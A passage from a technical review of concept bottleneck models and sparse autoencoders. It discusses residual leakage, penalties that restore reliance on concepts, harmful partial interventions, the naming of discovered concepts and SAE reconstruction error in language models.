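| Corrupt the concepts: use those predicted for another random image | Accuracy falls to near chance | Accuracy falls |
| Corrupt the residual: use arbitrary values | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls toward what the concepts alone allow |

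The experiments used image classifiers with up to 64 residual numbers. During training, the head received the true concepts, and errors in the final prediction couldn't alter the concept scores. This prevented leakage into the scores, so any problem had to come from the residual.

On CUB, a model with an unrestricted residual relied almost entirely on that residual, even though the concepts were enough to identify every species. Its accuracy fell only from 79% to 75% when it was given another bird's concepts, but fell to 4% when its residual was corrupted. The same concept swap lowered the accuracy of a model without a residual to 2%.

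Correcting the concepts would not have revealed this by itself, because it raised accuracy from 79% to 93%, which looks like a successful intervention. True concepts probably help this much because they support a species that the residual already ranks near the top, so a small push can change the prediction. Another bird's concepts usually support a species that the residual ranks far down. The only warning sign in the correction test is that the model without a residual reached 99%.

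### Removing the overlap

The simplest remedy is to penalize correlation. Zabounidis and colleagues added the squared covariances between concept scores and residual numbers to the training loss:

Σ Cov(cᵢ, rⱼ)²

The printed formula omits the pairs where i = j. If the code also omitted them, the first residual number could copy the first concept without penalty. A second method, whitening, transforms the concepts and the residual together to make them all less correlated with one another.

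Both methods target only linear relationships. Suppose r is 0 for birds without red wings, and +1 or −1 equally often for birds with them. Then r is uncorrelated with "red wing", but its value still shows whether a bird has red wings.

Mutual information avoids this problem because it is zero only if the concepts and the residual are independent. It is hard to compute, so the researchers trained a second network, q(r | c), to estimate how likely each residual is given the concepts. The penalty is

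average of log q(r | c) over matching pairs − average of log q(r | c) over shuffled pairs

If the concepts carry no information about the residual, an image's own residual is no more likely given its concepts than another image's, and the penalty is zero. The penalty is only as reliable as q, since a poorly trained network could miss a relationship between the concepts and the residual.

The table compares the methods on CUB and CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 concepts are 20 broad categories with five classes each, so a model that predicts the class from perfect concepts alone can reach at most 20% accuracy. All numbers are percentages.

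| | Normal | Concepts corrected | Concepts corrupted | Residual corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| No residual | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| Unrestricted residual | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| Correlation penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
| Whitening | 60 | 68 | 59 | 2 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| **CUB** | | | | |
| No residual | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Unrestricted residual | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
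| Correlation penalty | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| Whitening | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |

On CIFAR-100, only the mutual-information penalty made the model depend on its concepts. The model trained with this penalty had 11% accuracy when the residual was corrupted, the same as the model with no residual, and 8% when the concepts were corrupted. If the residual contained no information about the broad category, accuracy with corrupted concepts could be at most about 5%, because a randomly swapped category would be right about one time in 20. The residual therefore still repeats some of the information in the concepts.

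The results for CUB show why the tests should be used together. Whitening and the mutual-information penalty both reached 96% accuracy with corrected concepts, but with corrupted concepts, whitening reached 60% and the penalty 19%. On knee X-rays, the two methods did about equally badly with corrupted concepts (38% and 40%), as they should. But corrupting the residual lowered accuracy from 71% to 56% with whitening and only from 67% to 66% with the penalty.

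Mutual information also predicted well how much corrections would help. On CIFAR-100, with a residual of 8 to 32 numbers, it accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy after correction, while correlation accounted for at most 13%. Its advantage over correlation was smaller and less consistent on CUB.

In these experiments, the penalty lowered normal accuracy by three percentage points on CUB and five on the X-rays, compared with an unrestricted residual. Zabounidis and colleagues (2026) studied five datasets and report that their mutual-information method restores reliance on the concepts without sacrificing predictive performance.

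Forcing a model to use its concepts makes sense only if the concepts are reliable. On a version of CUB with the original, noisy labels for each photograph, the mutual-information penalty lowered accuracy from 76% to 73%, and correcting every concept then raised it only to 75%. A model with an unrestricted residual made little use of these concepts, which was arguably better.

### Updating the residual after a correction

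A model can use the statistical link between concepts and residual to carry a correction over to the residual, instead of removing the link. Marcou and colleagues do this in their residual stochastic concept bottleneck model (Res-SCBM) of October 2026. For each image, the model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept logits z_c and the residual logits z_r, which are scores before conversion to probabilities. The distribution has means μ_c and μ_r and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the logits vary together. The model then samples a yes or no for each concept and each residual variable and passes them all to a linear head.

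When a user corrects a concept to "no", its logit moves to a low value, taken from the 5th percentile of the probabilities that the model predicted for that concept in training. For "yes", the model uses the 95th percentile. If the user corrects every concept, the residual logits then follow the conditional distribution

z_r | z_c ~ N(μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹(z_c − μ_c), Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr)

The first term in the brackets is the new mean and the second is the new covariance. If the user corrects only some concepts, the same rule also updates the others.

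In the example of the red wing, suppose the concept logit has a mean of 2 and the residual logit a mean of 1.5, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 82%. Let both variances be 1 and the covariance 0.6. Correcting the concept to "not red" sets its logit to, say, −3. The residual's new mean is

1.5 + 0.6 × (−3 − 2) = −1.5

This corresponds to a probability of 18%, so the residual now also indicates that the wing is probably not red. If the covariance were zero, the mean would stay at 1.5.

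Marcou and colleagues also add a training term that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, which measures the prediction error when every concept has its true value. They tested the model on CUB and on AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animals, with a full and a reduced concept set for each. The reduced sets kept 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and 9 of AwA2's 85, the latter including "stripes", "flippers" and "fierce". The table shows accuracy in percent before any corrections.

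| | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic CBM, no residual | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Res-SCBM without the extra training term | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
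| Linear head on true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

With the full concept sets, the residual made little difference. With the reduced sets, it raised accuracy by 19 points on CUB and 23 on AwA2 compared with the stochastic CBM. (The ordinary network's accuracy also differs between the two versions of CUB because the researchers matched its size to the number of concepts.)

Correcting all 22 concepts also raised the Res-SCBM's accuracy on CUB, from 68% to above 90%. A linear head could not reach that accuracy with the true concepts alone, so the residual supplied information that the concepts lacked.

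These results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the joint distribution. The default model had 20 residual variables. When Marcou and colleagues increased this to 500 and left out the extra training term, correcting concepts had almost no effect on accuracy, even though the model still updated its residual after each correction. With the term, a model with 500 variables responded to corrections about as well as one with 20.

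The update can fail because the covariance describes links within the prediction for a single image. The predicted means of a concept and a residual variable could always rise and fall together across a dataset, while their covariance for each image stays near zero. Correcting the concept would then leave the residual almost unchanged. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest encouraging stronger covariances in future work.

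### Measuring reliance on the residual path

A residual can determine most of a model's predictions even after all information about the named concepts is removed from it. In October 2025, Debot and Marra therefore measured reliance on the residual path, or sidechannel, directly by running each model in two modes. The default mode runs the model normally, and the bottleneck mode replaces the sidechannel with a value that doesn't depend on the image. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same prediction.

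This differs from completeness, which measures how much information the concepts contain. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score as I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), the share of the available label information that the concepts provide. Suppose the concepts fully determine the label, but a linear head gives every concept zero weight and predicts from one unnamed number. Debot and Marra point out that the completeness score would be 1, because that number contains nothing beyond the concepts. In bottleneck mode, however, the model would make the same prediction for every image, so with two equally common classes its SIS would be 50%.

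The SIS is easy to understand, but it needs a baseline. If a model predicts "no" for 90% of images and relies only on its sidechannel, a bottleneck mode that always predicts "no" would still give an SIS of 90%. The margin of error is also larger than the paper states. For 1,000 test images and an SIS of 60%, the paper reports a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but its own formula gives about 56% to 64%.

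To make models rely less on the sidechannel, Debot and Marra penalize differences between the two modes during training. They trained five types of model with 13 penalty weights and three sizes, then plotted accuracy against SIS, keeping only the models that no other model of the same type beat on both measures. The two datasets were CelebA, where models predict whether a face is male, young or attractive from an incomplete set of concepts such as "blond hair", and MNIST-Addition, where they add two handwritten digits and the concepts are the digits themselves.

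Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values on both datasets. Even on MNIST-Addition, where the concepts are complete and the sidechannel isn't needed, models with a neural network head used it. With the penalty, these models stopped relying on the sidechannel and kept their high accuracy.

On CelebA, higher independence generally lowered accuracy, but sometimes only slightly. The most accurate linear-head model trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% without it. Its largest weights for "young" shifted from unnamed numbers to concepts such as "gray hair". Models trained with the penalty also responded better to corrected concepts.

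Part of the difference in SIS may come from the definition of bottleneck mode. Models trained with the penalty learned a replacement for the sidechannel, while the others received its average value, which they may never have seen in training. An unfamiliar input could change a prediction even if the model doesn't depend heavily on the sidechannel.

For linear heads on MNIST-Addition, the curve was close to a choice between high accuracy and high independence. These heads treat each possible sum as a separate yes-or-no question, and no linear formula can separate 7 from both 6 and 8. The sidechannel supplied the combinations of digits that the head couldn't compute. A linear head that picks the sum with the highest score could avoid this problem. If it gives each candidate sum s the score 2s(a + b) − s², where a and b are the digits, the correct sum always scores highest.

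Other ways of encouraging models to use concepts worked less well. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) randomly drops the sidechannel during training so that the model learns to predict without it. Debot and Marra found that a version of this method improved SIS only as far as it didn't reduce accuracy.

### Whether extra information is a defect

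Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models with incomplete concepts need information from outside them, and that the aim should be to keep it from interfering with corrections. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. In the notation of mutual information, where C is the true concepts, Ĉ the model's scores, R the residual, X the input and Y the label, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains all the label information in the input that the concepts lack.
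- **Localization:** I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). A concept's own contribution to the label is in its score, where a correction can change it. The subscript −i means all concepts except i.

Localization is hard to train for directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga proposes the training term that Marcou and colleagues adopted, the prediction error after correcting every concept. In the red-wing example, this term favors the head that uses only c. Whenever the model misjudges a wing, training corrects c but not r, so a head that relies on r makes more mistakes.

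He tested this on CUB with 22 concepts. With so few concepts, several models with extra information stopped responding to corrections, but they responded again after training with the new term. One of them was the bird classifier described earlier, which has 500 unnamed numbers. It detected concepts about as well as a model with little leakage (93.7% against 93.9%, where chance is 50%).

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 that matched when he trained the low-leakage model twice with different random seeds. Without the new training term, only 2.0 matched. He concludes that the model with 500 extra numbers uses its concepts in nearly the same way as the low-leakage model.

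This is good evidence that the training term makes a head use its concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts explain the predictions. Five large weights can contribute less in total than 500 smaller ones, and a weight's influence also depends on how large its input is. The extra numbers raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points, so they must have changed the prediction for at least a quarter of the images. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but argues that when the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage can't explain more and is less accurate.

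Researchers who consider extra information a defect point to cases where corrections fail. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary CBM's error. Penalizing extra information made corrections more useful, mainly when many concepts were corrected. On AwA2, where all the models contained little extra information, the models responded almost identically to corrections. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained with a similar penalty improved with each additional group of corrected concepts.

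Noisy inputs are a harder test, because noise corrupts the residual path as well as the concepts, and correcting the concepts doesn't repair the residual. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) describes an experiment in which half of the input information was random noise. One model that placed no limit on information bypassing its concepts had a very large error, and recovered poorly even after the researchers corrected every concept.

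These failures show that extra information can interfere with corrections, but Espinosa Zarlenga's results show that it doesn't always. The two sides also want different things from a model. Debot and Marra note that a model may respond well to corrections while still getting much of its information from the sidechannel. Such a model may satisfy a radiologist who wants to fix its mistakes, but not one who needs to know every reason for a diagnosis.

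### Corrections that make predictions worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in October that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji are both co-authors, and Banerji also worked on the critical study of leakage by Parisini and colleagues.

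They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = average loss with S corrected − average loss with no corrections

The residual stays fixed while the concepts are corrected. Harm is positive if the corrections make predictions worse on average. It is called full harm when every concept is corrected and partial harm when only some are. Partial harm matters more in practice because few users will check hundreds of concepts.

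Their proof uses a small example, restated here with birds. Suppose the task is to predict the number c + 10u, where c is 1 for a red wing and u is 1 for a hooked beak. The two features are independent, and each is present half the time. The concept set contains only "red wing". The residual z is 1 if the model's score for "red wing" differs from u and 0 if they match, so the head must compare z with the score to recover u.

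Suppose a bird has a hooked beak (u = 1) and no red wing, so the correct answer is 10. The model wrongly scores "red wing" as 1, which matches u, so z is 0. The head infers a hooked beak and predicts 1 + 10 = 11, an error of 1. If a user then corrects "red wing" to 0, z stays at 0, so the head infers that u is also 0 and predicts 0, an error of 10.

If the model misjudges 1% of wings, correcting those mistakes raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can make this increase arbitrarily large. Yet localization holds exactly, and sufficiency nearly holds because the residual provides 0.92 of the 1 bit of missing information. The residual is also statistically independent of the concept, so a mutual-information penalty would not detect the problem.

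Espinosa Zarlenga's training term would discourage this particular residual, since recording the beak directly would leave no error after the correction. However, the term checks only the state in which every concept is correct. Verghese and colleagues add a second term, which penalizes each step that makes the prediction worse:

average of max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before)

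Training samples these steps at random, from the first correction to the last. The penalty can change the residual and the head but not the concept scores, so the model can't reduce it by making its concept predictions worse.

They first trained 10,500 small models on artificial data with five known concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones. Without either training term, 84% of the possible orders of correction included a harmful state. Full harm increased as the hidden concepts became more important to the task. Espinosa Zarlenga's term made full correction beneficial on average, but partial harm remained. Adding the second term reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%.

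The CUB experiment used 80 different sets of 50 concepts, with three models trained on each set and 32 residual numbers per model. The concepts were then corrected in 512 random orders. Without either term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still included a partly corrected state that was worse than no correction. Adding the second term reduced that share to 51.4%. Accuracy before corrections was about 78% in all three cases.

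The harm was common but small on average. The 91.2% includes any increase in loss above a hundred-millionth. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the worst partial state raised the loss by an average of 0.0054, equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct species by about 0.995. The second term reduced this increase to 0.0004. These are averages over all test images, so the changes for individual birds could be much larger.

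The benefit of correcting all 50 concepts was also tiny, a decrease of 0.0019 in the loss, whereas correcting 22 raised the Res-SCBM's accuracy by more than 20 points. A likely reason is that Marcou and colleagues, like Koh and colleagues, gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, which makes corrections unusually informative, while Verghese and colleagues labeled each photograph individually. Individual labels also made corrections almost useless in the 2023 experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues, where correction raised accuracy only from 76% to 77% with an unrestricted residual. Large gains from corrections on CUB may therefore depend partly on labels that reveal the species, which a user looking at a single photograph would not have.

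## Turning the residual into named concepts

If researchers can name everything in the residual that the task needs, a model can predict from concepts alone without losing accuracy. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed an early method of this kind, the Res-CBM, in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*.

### How Res-CBM works

Res-CBM uses CLIP, so each concept vector is the text embedding of a word. The base set combines general concepts with words related to the classes. A larger candidate bank, made of nouns and adjectives from descriptions of photographs, supplies the new concepts. The method has four steps:

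1. Train a linear head on the scores for the base concepts.
2. Add a few free vectors, which start at random, and train them with a second linear head to improve the predictions.
3. Remove one free vector and train a new vector in its place, which must both help the predictions and lie close to words in the candidate bank.
4. Repeat step 3 until no free vectors are left.

The first two steps run together. Let W hold the base concept vectors and U the free vectors, and let g and r be their heads. For each batch of images, training makes two passes:

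first pass: minimize L(g(Wx), y) by changing g

second pass: minimize L(g(Wx) + r(Ux), y) by changing r and U

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, and both passes also penalize complex heads. The second pass keeps g fixed, so the free vectors learn only to correct the errors that the named concepts leave. This resembles the hybrid post-hoc CBM, PCBM-h, except that the second head receives a few numbers instead of the whole embedding.

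In step 3, the new vector v starts near the average of the base concepts, not at the free vector it replaces. It joins the first pass, which now has an extra term:

α × (1 − average cosine similarity between v and its M closest candidate words)

Shang and colleagues got the best results with M = 5 and α = 0.1. The remaining free vectors keep training in the second pass, so they can capture what v misses, but anything still missing once the last free vector is gone is lost.

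### Accuracy before and after

Shang and colleagues tested the method on CUB and on five groups of images from LAD, a dataset with labeled attributes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Base concepts | After discovery | Linear head on the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 79.0 | 89.8 | 94.3 |
| Electronics | 77.1 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Fruit | 43.6 | 66.2 | 73.9 |
| Hairstyles | 14.3 | 38.6 | 49.2 |
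| Vehicles | 75.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| CUB (birds) | 59.9 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Average | 58.2 | 70.1 | 77.2 |

The new concepts closed 63% of the average gap to the linear head, but only 21% on CUB. The researchers suspect that common words can't capture the differences between similar species, and suggest using a more specialized candidate bank for such datasets.

Two of the discovered concepts were "nectar", which helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough", which helped separate hawthorns from peaches. "Rough" describes something visible, but "nectar" is harder to interpret because the vector may be responding to flowers in the background.

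They also proposed a measure called concept utilization efficiency:

CUE = 10,000 × accuracy / (number of concepts × average letters per concept)

On CIFAR-10, Res-CBM reached 88.0% accuracy with 247 concepts averaging seven letters, which gives a CUE of 5.09. LaBo used only 100 concepts, but they averaged 27 letters, and its CUE was 3.14. An ordinary post-hoc CBM scored slightly higher than Res-CBM, at 5.11, even though its accuracy was only 80.4%. On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM had the highest CUE, 2.54, and the next best was 1.36.

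CUE is meant to discourage long lists of wordy concepts, but it rewards brevity too strongly. A model with ten five-letter concepts that guesses at random on CIFAR-10 would have a CUE of 20, about four times Res-CBM's. CUE also doesn't measure whether the concepts match their names.

### What a later comparison adds

Gong and colleagues report that Res-CBM with a larger CLIP model averaged 83.39% accuracy across 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear head. The gap was less than one percentage point on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but 7.5 points on skin lesions and 9.4 on aircraft models.

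We can't tell from the four-point gap how much of the missing information Res-CBM named, because the comparison leaves out the accuracy of the base concepts alone. The new concepts recovered 68% of the lost accuracy if the base concepts reached 75%, but only 26% if they reached 82%. Part of the gap may also come from the linear head's richer image features.

LaBo and PCBM-ReD, which selects its phrases by reconstruction error, were both more accurate than Res-CBM on the same datasets. Words can therefore recover more of the accuracy than Res-CBM did, although LaBo's phrases are much longer than Res-CBM's.

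### Finding what is missing from the head

Another approach is to decompose the head's weights instead of the embedding. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, did this with OpenCBM, which lets users choose any phrases as concepts after training. They trained an image network whose features line up with CLIP's, then wrote the weight vector of each class as

u = a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + aₖtₖ + R

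where t₁ to tₖ are the text embeddings of the user's phrases. The remainder R contains what the phrases fail to explain about the class. If R is large, the method searches a list of other phrases for the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to R, ignoring the sign. It subtracts the best multiple of that phrase from R and repeats until R is small enough.

On CUB, the full model was 83.3% accurate. Rebuilding the head from a random 5% of LaBo's phrases gave 44.1% accuracy, 10% gave 80.3%, and 20% gave 82.9%. LaBo has about 10,000 phrases for this dataset, so 10% is about 1,000, which is nearly the number of dimensions in this version of CLIP's embeddings (1,024). The same number of random vectors would probably do about as well.

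When Tan and colleagues searched for missing concepts for the yellow-breasted chat, a songbird, the first results included "tree" and "melodious song". They suggest such results could inspire experts to discover new knowledge. But a photograph can't show a song, so "melodious song" more likely came up because CLIP places the phrase near other text about songbirds.

### Newer ways to find missing concepts

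Res-CBM can only find words that are already in its candidate bank. *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025) removes this limit by training a small language model to turn CLIP embeddings back into text. Its method, HybridCBM, combines phrases from GPT-3.5 with learned vectors, which the small language model converts to text after training.

When the vectors were trained for accuracy alone, GPT-4o judged at most about 5% of their translations relevant to sample images of birds. (The paper prints the figure as 0.047%, but it may be a fraction, which would make it 4.7%.) Adding training terms that pull each vector toward its class name and make the vectors as a group resemble real phrases raised the share to 46%, close to the 48.5% for GPT-3.5's own phrases. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.60% to 84.54%, so vectors can be about equally accurate with or without sensible translations.

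The relevance test was lenient because GPT-4o was prompted to accept a phrase with any relationship to the image. A vector close to a class name can pass this test without describing any particular feature. The supplement to *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also reports that relevance fell to 39% when all the concepts were learned vectors.

*Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an agent that uses a classifier's mistakes as feedback to remove redundant concepts and propose missing ones, until the concepts reliably identify every class. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticizes learned vectors for their unclear meaning and instead has GPT-3.5 write concepts from a knowledge base about each class. Both methods start with words, so they have no vectors to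 translate, but they can miss features that the language model doesn't propose.

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for contradictions between known concepts. Imagine a traveler who measures only the distances to the North Pole and the South Pole, and expects one to rise whenever the other falls. Moving underground shortens both, which reveals that depth is missing from the traveler's concepts. In a model, they compare two known concept vectors with a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and flag that direction if

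sign(s₁₂) ≠ sign(s₁₃ × s₂₃)

Here s₁₂ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and s₁₃ and s₂₃ are their similarities to the SAE direction. These similarities give more weight to differences that affect the prediction. In 50 simulations of the traveler's problem, this weighted measure distinguished a round Earth from a flat one (p = 0.005), while ordinary similarity did not (p = 0.12).

The method requires a nonlinear classifier. With a linear one, only a single direction affects the prediction, so the weighted similarities are all +1 or −1 and the signs always agree. The method also doesn't name the directions it flags.

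SAEs have residuals too. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE, with 1,024 directions, to reconstruct the residual that an SAE trained on general web text leaves on specialized text. For one language model, this reduced unexplained variance from 43% to 28% on chemistry texts and from 55% to 28% on Russian texts.

One new direction responded to oxygen in chemistry, whereas the most similar directions in the original SAE responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Descriptions of the new directions were better at identifying the texts that activated them (0.75 against 0.67), though Koriagin and colleagues tested the new directions on chemistry and the original ones on general text. Training the second SAE on the residual may not be essential. An alternative is to add 1,024 directions to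 the original SAE and train only those. This explained slightly more variance on chemistry and Russian texts, but used more active directions per token.

### Where naming fails

A free vector has no particular reason to represent a single feature. The second head in Res-CBM multiplies Ux by a matrix of weights, B. For any invertible matrix M,

BUx = (BM⁻¹)(MU)x

so the vectors in MU support exactly the same predictions as those in U. If "orange" and "spotted" are both missing, one free vector could be their sum and the other their difference. When the two features are perpendicular and equally long, each mixture has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either one. The penalty on complex heads may favor some mixtures over others, but it doesn't favor those that match a word.

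Res-CBM's similarity term pulls new vectors toward words, but it averages over five words, so a vector can end up between all five. Even the right word may be a poor match, because the text and image directions for the same object can differ widely.

Replacing a vector with an imperfect phrase leaves a new residual. In the zebra–tiger example, the difference between the two classes' weights is (0.5, 0, −2). "Striped", with the vector (1, 0, 0), explains the first number and leaves a remainder of (0, 0, −2). Suppose the closest phrase is "orange", with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), which overlaps with "striped". OpenCBM's rule gives it a weight of −1.6 and leaves

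(0, 0, −2) + 1.6 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.96, 0, −0.72)

This is 36% of the remainder's original squared length. Now take a white striped animal with the embedding (2, 1.5, 0). The original margin is +1, which means zebra. Using only the two phrases, the margin is

0.5 × 2 − 1.6 × 1.2 = −0.92

so the prediction changes to tiger. The vector for "orange" also responds to stripes, and the animal has plenty of those. Refitting both weights gives 2 for "striped" and −2.5 for "orange", which restores the original margin exactly. But it also makes the weight of "striped" four times as large, so naming one missing concept has changed the explanation for another.

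A name can also be correct but too narrow. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested this with images of fictional robots, where the true rule for classifying them was known. One relevant concept was whether a robot had pointy or flat feet. The training images contained only six of the ten kinds of feet, so the researchers simulated annotators who listed those six as separate concepts. In the test images, 40% of the robots had one of the other four kinds. With every listed concept corrected, a CBM classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest correctly. With the general concept of pointy or flat feet, it classified 91% of these robots and 93% of the rest correctly.

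Concept embedding models, which also pass on information beyond the listed concepts, did not solve the problem. Their embeddings contained enough information about the unfamiliar robots' foot shape for a separate classifier trained on those robots to predict it with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the familiar kinds of feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. A search for missing concepts that uses only the training images could fail for the same reason.

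### Measuring the accuracy lost in naming

Shang and colleagues report accuracy with the base concepts and after discovery, but not with the free vectors learned in between. They also don't describe replacing each learned vector with the embedding of its closest word. They probably did so, because accuracy fell when they gave the similarity term very little weight, and vectors free to ignore the words should classify images at least as well if used directly. HybridCBM reports accuracy for the learned vectors, not their translations.

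To measure the loss, one could record accuracy on the same test images in five settings:

| Setting | Concepts | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base concepts only | Trained |
| Free | Base concepts and free vectors | Trained |
| Swapped | Base concepts and the phrases chosen to replace the vectors | Unchanged from "free" |
| Named | The same phrases | Retrained |
| Random | Base concepts and equally many random candidate phrases | Retrained |

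The accuracy lost in naming is "free" minus "named". The share of the improvement that survives is ("named" − "base") / ("free" − "base"). The "swapped" setting shows how well the phrases replace the vectors before a new head compensates. If the random phrases do as well as the chosen ones, the improvement comes from having more vectors, not from finding the right names.

On Shang and colleagues' six datasets, "base" averaged 58.2% and the final model averaged 70.1%. If the free vectors matched the linear head at 77.2%, replacing them with named concepts lost 7.1 points and kept 63% of their improvement over "base". If the free vectors reached only 72%, replacing them lost 1.9 points and kept 86% of the improvement.

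CIFAR-10 allows a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to naming. With ten classes, a linear head uses at most ten directions, and Res-CBM had ten free vectors. These could in principle recover almost all of the linear head's 88.6% accuracy, even if the base concepts were useless. The final model reached 88.0%, so naming probably lowered accuracy by about half a point. On CIFAR-100, 15 free vectors can't cover all the directions that a linear head for 100 classes may use, so the final gap of two points could come from that limit or from naming.

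A small loss doesn't prove that the names are right, because the scores for the phrases can leak other information. In the robot experiment, the accuracy of a CBM with concepts written by a language model fell from 72.7% to 64.1% when Skirzyński and colleagues replaced its scores with the true concept values. Rounding the model's own scores to yes or no caused a similar drop. The "named" setting should therefore also be tested with true labels where they exist for the new concepts.

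## The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders in language models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their directions instead of taking them from a list of concepts, but they still leave a residual. In a language model, an SAE usually reconstructs an activation, the list of numbers that one layer produces for one token. Researchers call the residual the reconstruction error, or sometimes "dark matter".

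### The substitution test

To measure how the error affects a language model's predictions, researchers replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and check how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on nine language models. They trained each SAE on the model's middle layer, with four times as many directions as the activation has dimensions and at most 64 used per token. The loss rose by between 0.080 and 0.238. For GPT-2, it rose from 3.958 to 4.038, which is equivalent to lowering the probability of every correct token by 8%. For Pythia-6.9B, which had the largest increase, the equivalent reduction is 21%.

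Many papers convert the rise into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with baseline − normal loss)

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) measures loss recovered against a baseline that replaces the activation with zeros. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average activation, which is a stricter baseline because the average already contains the most common features. Suppose the normal loss is 2.5 and the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.6. If zeros raise it to 12.5, the loss recovered is 99%. If the average activation raises it to only 7.5, the same SAE scores 98%, so its apparent shortfall doubles from 1% to 2%.

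A small rise in loss can also be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which other researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million directions into GPT-4. The resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Replacing several layers at once is a harder test. *ReSAE* (2026) compares the rise in loss from replacing the layers together with the sum of the rises from replacing each layer alone. In one version of its test, every SAE receives the original activation. In the other, later SAEs receive activations that earlier reconstructions have already changed, so errors can build up.

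### Linear and nonlinear error

If the error came only from directions that the SAE has not learned, a larger SAE should eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this by asking how well a linear formula can predict the error from the activation. They fitted a matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to the error e, and then split the error in two:

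linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

In the earlier animal example, two concepts rebuilt the embedding (p, q, r) as (p, q, 0). The error is (0, 0, r), and a matrix that copies the third number of the embedding predicts it perfectly, so all of it is linear. If an SAE has learned the third direction but sets values of r below 1 to zero, the third number of the error is r when r is below 1 and zero otherwise. No linear formula fits this exactly, so part of the error is nonlinear.

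Engels and colleagues tested 329 publicly released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix to predict the reconstruction error from the model's activations, using 150,000 activations for fitting and another 97,000 for testing. The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A separate linear formula predicted the error's squared length better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance in nearly all cases.

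The SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this shrinkage alone does not explain the predicted error. If every reconstruction were simply too short, the error would be a fixed fraction of x, and the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as x. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and x was only about 0.5.

With the number of active directions per token held fixed, adding directions to the SAE reduced the linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the two middle layers with the most SAEs to compare. The nonlinear error fell somewhat in four other layers, though there were fewer SAEs to compare there. Allowing more active directions per token reduced the nonlinear error too, but it makes each explanation longer.

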